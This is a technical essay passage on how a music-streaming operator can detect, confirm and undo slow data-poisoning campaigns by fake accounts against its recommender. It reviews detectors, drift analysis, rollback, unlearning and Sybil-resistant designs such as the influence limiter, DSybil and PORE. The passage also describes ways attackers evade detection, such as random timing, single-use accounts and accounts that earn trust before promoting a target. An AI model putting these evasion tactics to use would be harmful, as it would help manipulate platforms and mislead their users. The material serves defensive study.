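A careful attacker may leave no pair of accounts similar enough to link. The operator can still test whether a song's listeners include too many slightly suspicious accounts, without deciding which ones are fake.

Higher criticism is a statistical method for this. The operator gives each account a p-value, the probability that a genuine account would look at least as suspicious. If all N accounts are genuine, about 1 per cent of them should have p-values below 0.01. Higher criticism measures the excess at every possible cutoff p and takes the largest:

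HC = max over p of (number of accounts below p − Np) / √(Np(1 − p))

Suppose 20,000 genuine users and the 600 fake accounts have recently played the song in the running example. Each account has a score for how much its timing, sources and other songs overlap with those of the other listeners. The genuine users' scores follow a bell curve, and the fake accounts' scores average two standard deviations higher.

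| Cutoff | Accounts expected by chance | Accounts found | Of which fake | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,030 | 1,383 | 383 | 11 |
| 1% | 206 | 423 | 223 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 103 | 83 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 28 | 26 | 18 |

Detecting that a group exists takes much less evidence than identifying its members. The evidence that something is wrong with the song's audience is overwhelming at every cutoff, but at 1 per cent almost half of the accounts found are genuine, and at 0.1 per cent the operator finds only 83 of the 600 fake accounts.

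A scan statistic instead detects concentrated activity. It searches many combinations of places and periods for the largest excess, then compares that excess with the largest one the same search would find by chance. Suppose 500 networks each supply an average of 14 of the song's genuine plays a week, and the attacker uses 50 of them. In the second week, the campaign adds 231 plays, or fewer than five per network. If these counts have the same ratio of variance to mean as the song's daily total, the added plays amount to about 0.65 standard deviations for each network, but about 4.6 for the 50 networks combined.

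The operator doesn't know which 50 of the 500 networks to add up, and with so many possible choices, some would always look suspicious. The scan therefore has to use groups defined independently of the play counts. If one internet provider owns all 50 networks, the operator can scan provider by provider. With 100 providers and every run of consecutive weeks within an eight-week period, there are 3,600 combinations. A threshold of about 4.2 standard deviations above the expected count would keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent. On average, the campaign passes this threshold at the end of the second week, after 315 fake plays and before the recommender with the shorter memory exceeds its tolerable displacement on day 18.

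These figures apply to one song that the operator already suspects. A scan of the whole catalogue would need a higher threshold. Both methods also assume that genuine accounts behave independently, but listeners to the same song do not. The operator should therefore set the thresholds by running the same test on songs of similar size and genre.

### Small numbers of well-concealed profiles

*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how few fake profiles a detector can find when they imitate genuine users. Its method, STOP, links two users who have rated at least ten of the same items. It first discards users who seem unlikely to be connected with an attack, so fake accounts make up a larger share of the rest. It then removes links that look accidental and separates lasting similarities from short-lived ones, because joint action on a target tends to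 be brief. Finally, it flags accounts that lie unusually close to or far from the centre of the remaining data.

Feng and colleagues tested STOP on three public datasets with seven kinds of attack. Fake accounts made up 0.35 to 1.65 per cent of users in most of the tests. STOP detected more than 97 per cent of them in all but one of the reported combinations, a test with six fake accounts in which it detected 71 per cent. Its false-alarm rate was never above 1 per cent.

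Feng and colleagues then reduced the number of fake accounts in a dataset of 2,848 users. With six fake accounts, STOP found all of them for every attack type except one, for which it found none. With three, it found none for four of the attack types. Feng and colleagues suggest that attacks this small cannot do much damage, but they measured damage by how often the top 50 recommendations contained something the user had interacted with. Like other measures of overall accuracy, this might hardly change when an attack successfully promotes one item.

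The results also depend on settings that would be hard for an operator to choose. In one test, STOP found 83 per cent of the fake accounts when the threshold for separating lasting from short-lived links was 0.45 or lower, and none when it was above 0.5. Feng and colleagues set it to 0.5, and could see which value worked because they had planted the fake accounts themselves.

STOP flagged 10 or 11 accounts in each of four real datasets of a million ratings. One belonged to an Amazon customer who had given five stars to 14 of 22 books and a low rating to one, with the comment "Wish for a better ending". Many honest readers rate books this way. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that promotions or gift cards could explain some of the patterns, and recommend checking them against the platform's logs.

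STOP compares every pair of users, which took 32 minutes for a dataset of 5,950 users. At the same rate per pair, the same machine would need about two and a half years for a service with 1.2 million users. To reduce the work, Feng and colleagues propose comparing each user only with the most similar others. Finding the target first takes less computation. *Meet Trick With Trick* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) detects the target early and then looks for the fake profiles. It reports false-alarm rates that are lower than those of competing methods by an average of 17 to 26 per cent for four kinds of attack.

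STOP's success against small groups is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether STOP would detect slow poisoning. The planted ratings had no recorded times, and Feng and colleagues left coordinated attacks and attacks on several targets to future work.

### Fans and promotions that look coordinated

Accounts in real communities can match as often as fake accounts. If two listeners each play 20 songs a week from a genre of 500, they will match 6.4 times in eight weeks on average, and nearly a third of such pairs will match at least eight times. Group size doesn't distinguish real groups from fake ones, because thousands of genuine fans would all be linked together.

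The operator should therefore estimate how many matches would occur by chance among people with similar tastes. One way is to shuffle each account's plays between weeks, keeping the songs it played and its number of plays per week, and count the matches again. Shuffling removes most matches that come from a shared schedule but keeps most of those that come only from shared taste.

Genuine fans also tend to play the same songs around the same time when an album comes out or a promotion runs. The recommender can have the same effect, because it shows the same song to similar people on the same day. If the logs record how each listener reached a song, the operator can leave out plays that followed a recommendation, a playlist or a notification. Matches among the remaining plays are less likely to be innocent, but the operator needs further evidence to decide that a group is malicious.

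### Shared networks

Thousands of strangers can use the same network address through a university, a mobile carrier or a proxy. Cao and colleagues found that most addresses on Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. An operator can give these heavily shared addresses little weight, as it can with popular songs. Device identifiers and browser cookies can also distinguish people who share an address.

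Attackers may have many addresses too. The 2 million accounts that SynchroTrap caught had used about 1.2 million addresses. A rule that flagged only addresses with hundreds of accounts could have missed many of these accounts.

### Randomised timing and accounts used once

Short time windows rarely link fake accounts that act at random times. If two accounts each play the target song nine times at random over 60 days, on average only about 0.1 pairs of their plays will fall within an hour of each other. Widening the window to a day raises the average to about 2.7 pairs, but two genuine listeners who play the song equally often would have just as many. Timing then can't distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones, so the operator has to compare which items the accounts used and where they connected from.

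Some methods ignore timing. *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2016) finds suspicious accounts using only the pattern of their connections, such as which accounts they follow on Twitter. Changing when the accounts act therefore doesn't hide them, though an attacker can still evade detection by giving each account a different set of filler items.

Accounts used only once leave no repeated matches, but the operator can link the devices, networks or payment cards behind them, since an attacker who discards accounts may reuse those. Delaying the influence of new accounts also helps. Lathia and colleagues did this by ignoring an account's ratings until it returned in a later week. With single-use accounts, the campaign in the running example would need 5,490 accounts instead of 600. The attacker would have to register about 90 a day for 60 days, which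 a test on new registrations might detect.

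## Telling an attack from a real change in taste

After a drift alarm, the operator knows that an item's figures have changed, but not why. Suppose the daily plays of the song in the running example have risen by 96. A television series may have used the song, summer may have begun, a redesigned app may have started playing songs automatically, or 600 fake accounts may be responsible. CUSUM uses only the daily counts, so if they are the same in each case, it gives the same result. Similarly, seasonal use, software updates and attackers' new tools all change the traffic in the device networks that *ExLightNet* monitors for intrusions.

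### When retraining completes the attack

Many systems respond to drift by retraining on the newest data, which is the right response to some attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, study attackers who change their behaviour to get past a classifier already in use. Once someone has labelled the new behaviour as malicious, the defender wants the model to learn from it. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* describes a phishing detector that retrains automatically. When a simulated campaign introduced disguised web addresses, the system detected the change within 18 seconds, then retrained and deployed its model in another 27 seconds.

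A recommender learns what people like from what they play, so retraining it on fake plays does what the attacker wants. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* reports an experiment in which an anomaly detector adapted to an attack in a similar way. The attacker used a loudspeaker to disturb a motion sensor, and the detector treated the new readings as drift and trained a second model on them.

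### Valid and adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish valid drift from adversarial drift. Valid drift comes from a change in whatever produces the data, such as people's tastes. Adversarial drift comes from an attacker injecting false data, which can make a model adapt when nothing has really changed or slow its adaptation to a real change.

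In instance-based poisoning, the attacker injects separate corrupted examples. In concept-based poisoning, the false examples form a consistent pattern, so tests for outliers or noise do not catch them. For example, fake accounts might imitate one group of listeners and all favour the same song.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data. It works in four steps:

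1. Reconstruct each new example's features and class from the compressed description, and measure the error.
2. Average the errors over a batch of 25 to 100 examples.
3. Fit a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend.
4. Test whether the trend at one batch helps to predict the trend at the next. If it does not, signal drift.

The detector has two protections against poisoned data. One limits how far extreme examples can alter the network during training. The other uses a separate model of noise to switch off individual inputs that look corrupted. With both, the detector should keep following valid drift while poisoned examples have little effect on it.

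Korycki and Krawczyk compared it with five existing detectors on 12 data streams of about one to ten million examples, none of them from a recommender. To simulate instance-based attacks, they gave between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples a random wrong label. For concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. They measured how accurate a classifier remained when it used each detector to decide when to update.

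The new detector had the best robustness score on every stream. Its scores averaged 0.82 for instance-based attacks and 0.75 for concept-based ones, while the next best detector averaged 0.66 and 0.46. The limit on extreme examples helped more against instance-based attacks, and switching off inputs helped more against concept-based ones.

The meaning of these scores is unclear. The paper defines the score as the fraction of performance lost but treats higher scores as better, so the scores may really be the fraction kept. Its formula for combining five attack levels also averages twice, so no combined score could exceed 0.2. Korycki and Krawczyk (2024) published a two-page correction, which is worth checking before relying on the scores.

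Even if the ranking is right, the experiments don't show that the detector can identify the cause of a change. Randomly wrong labels are ordinary noise, which the paper distinguishes from an attack. The experiments also measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector accepted valid drift and rejected false drift. Korycki and Krawczyk expect valid drift to become more common as the stream continues, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. But slow poisoning also grows steadily, and a new trend also starts with a few people, so an operator who followed this reasoning could accept a poisoning campaign and reject a real trend.

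### Limits found in later work

Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, examined what an attacker can do to a method that locates changes in an average. They altered some readings in Beijing air pollution data to create a false change in January 2020. An existing robust method found two changes in the original data but only the false one in the altered data. Li and Yu's own method found the same two changes in both versions.

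They also proved that if an attacker controls a fraction ε of the data, no method can be sure of locating a genuine shift smaller than roughly √ε standard deviations, however much data there is. With an attacker share of 5 per cent, that is about 0.22 standard deviations, or a quarter of a star for the film ratings in the earlier example. This is a worst case that leaves out constant factors, and a five-star scale gives the attacker less room than the theorem allows. The theory also requires ε to be below one half. Once most of an item's data are fake, finding genuine changes may be impossible.

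Some recent methods rely on assumptions that slow poisoning breaks. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), which looks for injected nodes in a graph, assumes that natural drift changes its score gradually, while an attack lowers it at once. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that learning converges under a defence that checks tasks against each other if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. A campaign that adds fake plays to every daily update does not meet this condition while it lasts.

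*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* proposes adding different amounts of noise to an input and observing how the model's output changes. Its preliminary results on network intrusions and Android malware are encouraging. But a fake play of a song can be identical to a genuine one, so the operator needs evidence beyond the play itself.

### Checks in order of cost

The operator should start with the easiest check, which is whether the change came from logging or the product. A new version of the app may count a play after ten seconds where the old one counted it after thirty, or a fault may record some plays twice. The operator can compare the count with a separate record, such as royalty statements, and look for changes to the app, the ranking rules or the editors' playlists around the time the rise began. CUSUM tends to date the start of a slow rise too late, so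 the search should go back further than its estimate.

A counting error usually affects many songs, and only on the versions of the app that contain it. If correcting the error removes the rise, the investigation can stop. If the operator finds no such error, an attack and a real change in taste both become slightly more likely.

The next step is to compare the song's rise in plays among the trusted cohort with its rise among everyone else, which takes little work if the cohort already exists. If plays have risen in the same proportion in both groups, the rise is probably genuine, unless fake accounts have got into the cohort. If plays have risen less in the cohort, there may be an attack, or the song may have become popular among people who rarely qualify for the cohort, such as teenagers without a payment card.

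The operator can then find out where the extra plays came from. This is a form of drift localisation, which *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) defines as finding the smallest part of the data outside which the distribution is the same before and after the change. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) explains that this largely reduces to a prediction problem. A classifier estimates the probability that each record came from after the change. If that probability clearly differs from the overall proportion of records from after the change, the record belongs to the part that changed. For plays of a song, the classifier could use the network, device, country and account age.

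The search can also find a change limited to a small subgroup. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* that common drift detectors may miss such changes.

An attack becomes much more likely if nearly all the extra plays come from a few networks or a batch of similar accounts, though a student radio station could produce the same pattern. A rise spread evenly over thousands of sources is only weak evidence of real interest, since attackers may use many addresses or pay real people.

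### Retraining without the suspected accounts

The most expensive check is to retrain the model without the suspected group and measure how far the target item falls:

1. Restore a copy of the model from well before the suspected start.
2. Retrain it on everything that has happened since then.
3. Restore the same copy again and retrain it without the suspected group's activity.
4. Compare how often the two models recommend the target.
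5. Repeat the comparison, this time leaving out ordinary listeners who played the song equally often on the same days.

The operator can also compare the target's vector in the two models, using Shams and Leith's measure of item-vector shift. Either comparison needs several training runs, because some of the difference will be due to chance.

Leaving out the whole group at once is important because removing one account at a time can miss the attack. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) examined an earlier method that approximately removes one user's data at a time and checks whether the model's error disappears. They showed that, in an idealised setting, even exact removal fails completely when two users hold copies of the same poisoned data, because removing one copy leaves the other. By day 32 of the running example, the 600 accounts have supplied 1,584 fake plays, fewer than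 three each on average, so removing any one account would change almost nothing.

Removing only part of a group can fail too. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites experiments on fairly simple attacks in which retraining without half of the manipulated data did not stop the attack, but retraining without all of it did. In the moving-average model with a window of 10,000 interactions, the song's displacement on day 32 is about 0.067 radii. Leaving out half of the fake plays reduces this to 0.034. If the song needs only 0.03 to enter many listeners' top 20, it will stay there, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the suspected accounts had no effect.

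UTrace ranks users by how strongly their data pushed the model towards the suspicious result. It measures this from records saved during training, so it does not need to retrain the model for each user. Rose and colleagues tested it on images, text and malware, with ten kinds of attack. The method assumes that honest data do not push the model strongly towards the suspicious result. This does not hold for a song in a recommender, because a genuine fan's plays raise the song's score just as a fake account's do.

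Retraining the recommender without a group's activity shows how much that activity affected a song's ranking, but is weak evidence of whether the accounts are fake. The song may fall just as far when the operator instead leaves out ordinary listeners who played it equally often. If it stays high without the suspected group, the rise may be genuine, or the operator may have missed part of the campaign. Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent person. On a music service, a real fan could lose an account, or a musician could lose several months' royalties.

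### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these results. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise.

Suppose CUSUM flags the song in the running example on day 32, using the stricter threshold for a catalogue of 100,000 songs. In past investigations, the operator found one attack for every 50 alarms with other causes, so the odds of an attack start at 1 to 50.

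The operator can calculate the likelihood ratio for the trusted cohort, which normally supplies 10 per cent of the song's plays. In the last 14 days there were 14,000 genuine plays and 1,071 fake ones. If the whole rise were genuine, the cohort should have supplied about 1,507 plays. It supplied 1,400, about 1.5 standard deviations fewer. For a bell curve, this gives a likelihood ratio of about e^(1.5²/2), or 3. The other probabilities in the table are assumptions, which the operator would have to estimate from past cases.

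| Evidence | Probability if there is an attack | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm | – | – | – | 1 to 50 |
| No logging or product change | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 1 to 32 |
| No rise in the trusted cohort | – | – | 3 | 1 to 11 |
| Nearly all extra plays come from one internet provider | 50% | 5% | 10 | about 1 to 1 |
| The song falls back after retraining without the suspected group | 80% | 20% | 4 | about 4 to 1 |

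The 79 per cent chance of an attack implied by the final odds is too high, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when there is an attack and when there isn't. Here the operator chose the suspected group from the provider's customers because they accounted for the extra plays, so leaving them out would make the song fall even if they were students who liked it. If this raises the probability of a fall without an attack from 20 to 75 per cent, the likelihood ratio is only 1.07 and the chance of an attack stays at about 50 per cent.

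The cohort result may not be independent of the provider result either. If the provider mainly serves students, and few students qualify for the cohort, a real fashion among students would leave the cohort unchanged, just as an attack would. Without the cohort's factor of 3, the chance of an attack is only about one in four.

The operator should therefore look for evidence that would be unlikely if a student fashion, the remaining innocent explanation, were the cause. For example, the suspected accounts may also have played the same obscure, unrelated songs on the same days, more often than shared taste would explain. If this happens in 60 per cent of attacks but only 3 per cent of student fashions, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds of an attack rise to about 20 to 1, or about 7 to 1 without the cohort.

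The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one alarm in 500 came from an attack, the same evidence would leave the odds at about 2 to 1. Because the operator searches all the providers, the 5 per cent in the table must be the chance that at least one of them would stand out during an innocent rise.

### When real listeners respond to the promotion

These calculations treat every extra play in an attack as fake. But a campaign that raises a song's ranking also brings it genuine plays. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes the general problem of recommenders training on data that earlier recommendations have already influenced.

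This feedback loop can magnify small advantages. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, cites simulations in which the loop made popular items even more popular. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated an online shop that periodically retrained its recommender. With most of the recommenders, purchases became more concentrated on a few items, although individual customers bought a wider range. *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (2020) warns that a system that ignores the loop will overestimate the items it has shown too often.

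Suppose every ten extra plays of the song, fake or genuine, lead to four more genuine plays a week later. CUSUM then raises the alarm on day 28 instead of day 32. By that day the attacker is adding 84 plays, and genuine listeners who would not have played the song without the campaign are adding another 33, so about 28 per cent of the rise is genuine.

With the feedback, the trusted cohort's plays of the song also rise, by 2.1 per cent over the 14 days before the alarm, while the song's total plays rise by 8.6 per cent. Comparing the two growth rates is as informative as it would be without the feedback, but an operator who checked only whether the cohort's plays had risen might decide that the song's rise was genuine. The feedback also makes the sources of the extra plays less concentrated, because the genuine plays come from everywhere.

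Retraining without the fake accounts leaves these genuine plays in the data, so the song keeps part of its gain. The operator can train a second model that also excludes plays that followed a recommendation of the song after the campaign's suspected start. The first model underestimates the campaign's effect, and the second probably overestimates it because the system would have made some of those recommendations anyway.

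The operator could measure the feedback more directly by recommending the song at its old rate to a random half of listeners and comparing their plays with the other half's. With 33 extra genuine plays a day, the two halves would differ by about 17 plays a day, and this difference would take about seven weeks to reach two standard deviations. An operator who must respond sooner will have to rely on the retrained models.

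Real listeners don't always add to a campaign's effect. On Amazon, genuine customers left more one-star reviews after sellers bought reviews. An attacker may also choose a song that is already becoming popular, so that valid and adversarial drift happen together. Even after proving that some accounts are fake, the operator still has to estimate how much of the song's rise the campaign caused.

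## Limiting and undoing the damage

An operator can respond long before it is sure of an attack, provided the first response is easy to reverse. When an attack seems as likely as not, the operator can keep suspect plays out of the model's training while it investigates. Banning accounts requires much stronger evidence.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost to genuine users | What the attacker can learn |
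|---|---|---|---|
| Hold suspect plays out of training | A credible alarm and a list of suspects | Real fans on the list temporarily stop influencing the song's ranking | The song has stopped rising |
| Reduce the weight of suspect plays | The same, or slightly weaker | Real fans on the list have less influence | The song is rising more slowly |
| Restore an earlier model and replay cleaned data | Strong evidence that the model has moved | Recommendations lose whatever real activity the replay leaves out | The song has dropped suddenly |
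| Remove the accounts | Strong evidence against each account | Innocent people lose their accounts | Which accounts the operator found |

### Holding suspect plays out of training

On day 32 of the running example, the account detector would flag about 500 fake accounts and 880 genuine listeners. Banning every flagged account would punish those listeners too.

A platform can still protect the model with a list that is far too inaccurate for bans by holding the flagged accounts' plays of this one song out of training, which does much less harm than banning them. If the flagged accounts play the song as often as other accounts of their kind, this removes 83 per cent of the fake plays and 4.4 per cent of the genuine ones. On day 60, about 31 fake plays would still reach the model, along with 956 genuine ones. In the moving-average model, that limits the displacement to about 0.032 radii, below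 the tolerable 0.05. With a window of 10,000 interactions, the displacement on day 32 is already 0.067, but it falls below 0.05 within about five days.

The operator should keep using the held plays for each listener's own recommendations. The attacker then sees nothing unusual in the fake accounts' feeds, but can still check the song's rank from another account. The operator should also store the held plays and set a date for deciding whether to count them, because a genuine new song could lose its most important weeks while its fans' plays are on hold.

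### Reducing the weight of suspect plays

The operator could instead count each suspect play at a fraction of its normal weight. If that fraction were the probability that the account is genuine, which is 64 per cent for the list above, the displacement could reach 0.13 radii on day 60. Keeping the displacement at 0.05 radii requires a weight of about 0.4 on day 32 and 0.12 on day 60. An attacker can offset any fixed weight above zero by adding plays.

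An operator can also lower an item's score when building the recommendation list, without changing the training data. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated this with 200 users, 1,000 items and coordinated accounts that acted on shared targets within narrow time windows. A penalty on synchronised activity reduced the targets' share of recommendations in all six combinations of dataset and recommender. A penalty on popular items gave less consistent results because it also lowered genuinely popular items. Reordering the list for variety sometimes increased the targets' share.

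The simulation assumed that the operator could measure synchronisation without error, and a campaign spread over weeks would show much less synchronisation to penalise. Li and colleagues recommend using signs of coordination to slow activity down or start an audit. They advise against automatic suppression because fans, civic movements and people responding to emergencies also act together.

### Removing accounts

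Once the operator excludes an account's plays from training, leaving the account open does little further harm to the model. The operator can therefore require stronger evidence before banning it. If banning an innocent person is 20 times as bad as leaving a fake account open, the operator should ban only accounts that are more than about 95 per cent likely to be fake. An operator that pays royalties may need to withhold payment for an account's plays before it has enough evidence for a ban.

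Each ban also gives the attacker information. If the operator removes accounts as soon as it finds them, the attacker can compare the banned accounts with the surviving ones and work out what led to their detection. Removing accounts in large batches at irregular intervals makes this harder.

### Rolling back when the start date is unknown

To undo past poisoning, an operator can restore a snapshot from before the campaign and replay the later activity without the suspected accounts, as in the retraining check described earlier. The current model can serve users until the restored one has caught up with the live data and the operator has checked its recommendations. If training runs ten times as fast as data arrive, replaying 32 days takes about three and a half days, including the data that arrive during the replay. The operator could use the old model immediately to save time, but then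 every listener's recommendations would not reflect the past month's activity.

The difficulty is choosing the snapshot. CUSUM's own estimate of the start tends to be late for a slow rise. A better method is to fit the daily counts with a flat average followed by a steady rise, and choose the start date that fits best. Even if the operator knows the true average and the noise is independent, this estimate has a standard error of about

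2/(β√n) days

where β is the daily growth in standard deviations and n is the number of days since the campaign began. For the running example on day 32, that is about seven days. For a campaign that grows by 0.6 plays a day, which the stricter CUSUM detects on day 84, it is about three weeks.

It is safer to restore a snapshot that is too old than one that already contains some of the poisoning, because the replay puts the genuine data back and the only drawback is more computing. The operator should therefore go back about two standard errors further than the estimate, or two weeks in the running example. This requires snapshots that are old enough. Keeping one a day for a week, one a week for three months and one a month for a year takes only about 32 snapshots and covers most slow campaigns.

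If the fake accounts are years old, the operator may have no snapshot from before their first activity. The operator can then correct just the target's vector by holding the users' vectors fixed and applying the least-squares formula given earlier to plays from unsuspected accounts. This takes very little computing, but it does not undo any changes the campaign caused in other vectors.

### Unlearning the fake activity

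Unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) presents them as a way to remove poisoned data without the computation that full retraining requires. Much of this research concerns people who ask a company to delete their data, but *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, treats spam as a separate case. Spam removal involves larger batches from many accounts, and no privacy rule sets a deadline. An operator that has already stopped the fake plays from reaching the model therefore has time for a full replay.

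*Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tests the removal of between 197 and 360 fake accounts, equal to 1 per cent of the real users. It compares how often the cleaned model and a model trained without the attack recommend the target. This is a good measure because it counts both leftover promotion and excessive demotion as errors. Excessive demotion is a particular risk when an operator wants quick results. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lowers the rank of chosen items 50 times as fast as existing unlearning methods. But the song in the running example has 1,000 genuine plays a day and should keep the rank that those plays support.

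Unlearning can also affect users who had no part in the attack. *Customized Retrieval-Augmented Generation with LLM for Debiasing Recommendation Unlearning* (2025) points out that removing one user's data from a shared model changes parameters that everyone's recommendations depend on.

In theory, removing all the injected interactions restores the model to what it would have learned from clean data. *Obliviate* (2026) shows this for injected interactions to which the model assigns a very low probability. Slow poisoning is harder to remove because the fake plays resemble genuine ones, so the operator will miss some. *Potion* (2024) tested this problem outside recommender systems, with only part of the poisoned data identified. Full retraining without the identified part reversed 41 per cent of the poisoning, while *Potion*'s method, which edits the trained model, reversed 94 per cent. Retraining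 is therefore a reliable standard only when the list of fake accounts is nearly complete.

An attacker may even want the operator to overcorrect. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes malicious deletion requests that make a model forget too much. On a music service, an attacker could send fake plays to a rival's song, hoping the operator will demote it. The operator should therefore remove only the effect of the fake plays and keep the song's genuine support.

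### The influence limiter

All these responses depend on identifying suspects. Another approach limits how much any account, fake or not, can influence the model. Resnick and Sami proposed an early version, the influence limiter, in 2007. Their *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarises how it works.

The influence limiter gives each account a separate balance for each listener who receives recommendations. When the account rates an item, the system records how far this moves the listener's predicted rating. If the listener later rates the item, the system raises the balance if the move made the prediction better and lowers it if the move made the prediction worse. It also limits each move so that the balance can't fall below zero, even in the worst case.

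Every account starts with a balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept from them. If n = 1,000 and c = 1, a new account starts with 0.001. The system measures damage as the increase in squared error. Suppose it predicts a 0.50 chance that a listener will like a song, and the new account's rating would normally raise this to 0.60. If the listener then disliked the song, the squared error would be 0.36 instead of 0.25, an increase of 0.11. That exceeds the account's balance, so the system raises the prediction only to 0.501.

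If the listener likes the song, the account has improved the prediction by about 0.001, and its balance doubles. After seven successes in a row, its balance is 0.114, enough to move a prediction from 0.50 to 0.60. Genuine newcomers go through the same process, so the recommender loses most of the information in their first few ratings.

n fake accounts can cause at most c of net damage, however they behave. This bound holds regardless of how many raters are honest. The information lost from each genuine rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c, so planning for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand means losing about ten more ratings from each genuine rater.

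Resnick and Sami also proved that no other method can do fundamentally better. A system needs many ratings to distinguish an informed person from someone guessing at random, so limiting the guesser also limits the informed person. A recommender designed to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everyone's ratings.

### DSybil

*DSybil* (2009) gets around this result by making more assumptions. Yu, Shi and colleagues designed it for services such as the news site Digg, where a story is either good or bad for a given reader. They assume that each reader has some like-minded "guides", who rarely vote for anything the reader would consider bad. They also assume that readers use the service long enough to learn whom to trust, and that a few very active guides cover most of the good stories. There must also be some limit, however large, on the number of fake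 votes for any one story.

DSybil keeps a separate set of trust scores for each reader, with every other account starting at zero. It can recommend a story if the accounts that voted for it have a combined trust of at least 1. If no story qualifies, DSybil picks one at random.

The reader's verdict then changes the trust values. If a randomly chosen story is good, its voters with no trust share 0.5 between them, and then the trust of all its voters doubles. If any recommended story is bad, the trust of its voters halves. Trust stays the same when a good story already had enough trusted votes, so fake accounts gain no trust by adding votes to it.

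This doubling is why DSybil can tolerate so many fake accounts. If ten accounts without trust vote for a good story, each ends up with a trust of 0.1, and a guide among them needs four more doublings to reach 1. If 10 billion fake accounts also vote for it, the guide starts with a ten-billionth and needs 34 doublings. The total number of bad recommendations therefore grows with the number of guides needed multiplied by the logarithm of the number of fake voters. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

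The DSybil team checked its assumptions on a year of Digg data with about 497,000 users and 44.7 million votes. Even if only one user in 100 shared a reader's taste, fewer than five guides covered 60 per cent of the stories. The team then calculated the worst case for someone who reads 20 stories a day from a pool in which half are bad. With 10 billion fake votes on a story, at most about 12 per cent of the recommendations would be bad. The maximum would be 6 per cent if the attack began after the reader had used DSybil for a day, and 4 per cent if it began after a month.

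These figures are theoretical upper bounds, based on real voting patterns but invented bad stories. The method suits a music service less well, because a song can be mediocre and a listener may skip a good one. Yu and colleagues say that DSybil can't handle services like Netflix, which need ratings on a finer scale.

### PORE

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different guarantee. If an attacker adds up to e fake users, at least r of a person's top N recommendations stay the same, no matter which items the fake users rate or how they rate them.

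PORE trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and recommends the items that most of them choose. When there are few fake users, many of the samples contain none. In one dataset of 943 users, each sample has 200. If an attacker adds one fake user, about 79 per cent of the samples are clean, but with ten, only 9 per cent are. Smaller samples are more likely to be clean, but the recommenders trained on them are less accurate.

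Without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as the ordinary recommenders it was built from. On a dataset of a million film ratings, 26 per cent of its top ten recommendations were films the user had rated in the held-out data, compared with 27 per cent for an ordinary item-based recommender. With another algorithm, PORE scored 36 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the ordinary version.

The guarantee itself is much more limited. With the default settings and a top-ten list, the theorem implies that PORE can't certify even one recommendation against more than 10 fake users in the dataset of 943 users (about 1.1 per cent), or more than 27 in the dataset of 6,040 (about 0.45 per cent).

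PORE would also be hard to run on a large platform. Each recommender can serve only the people in its own sample. With samples of 1,000, giving each of 1.2 million users 100 votes would take about 120,000 recommenders, and an online service would have to keep all of them up to date.

PORE's biggest gap for slow poisoning is that it covers only attacks on overall performance. A campaign can succeed by getting one song into everyone's top ten, and PORE would not prevent this even if it guaranteed the other nine places. Jia and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work and say the useful guarantee would be a limit on how many genuine users are recommended the target item.

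Some newer recommenders provably limit unwanted content in each user's feed, but they rely on feedback such as "Not Interested" clicks, which coordinated accounts can also supply.

### Accounts that earn trust and spend it later

Patient attackers can have their accounts behave well for weeks before promoting the target, and a trial period does not prevent this. As Yu and colleagues point out, if a system trusts an account after ten good votes, the attacker can cast ten good votes and then cheat. The system ignores accounts that are still on trial, so those ten votes do not help other users.

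The influence limiter's bound still holds against such accounts, because an account can do only as much damage as it has done good, plus c/n. But some of that good may be worthless, because an attacker can have fake accounts rush to rate songs that are obviously going to be hits. The accounts get credit for improving the predictions, although genuine listeners would have improved them soon afterwards. In the example above, an account could build up a balance of 0.114 this way. Five such accounts could then raise a listener's prediction for the target from 0.50 to 0.90, even if the listener would dislike it, and the system would record net damage close to zero.

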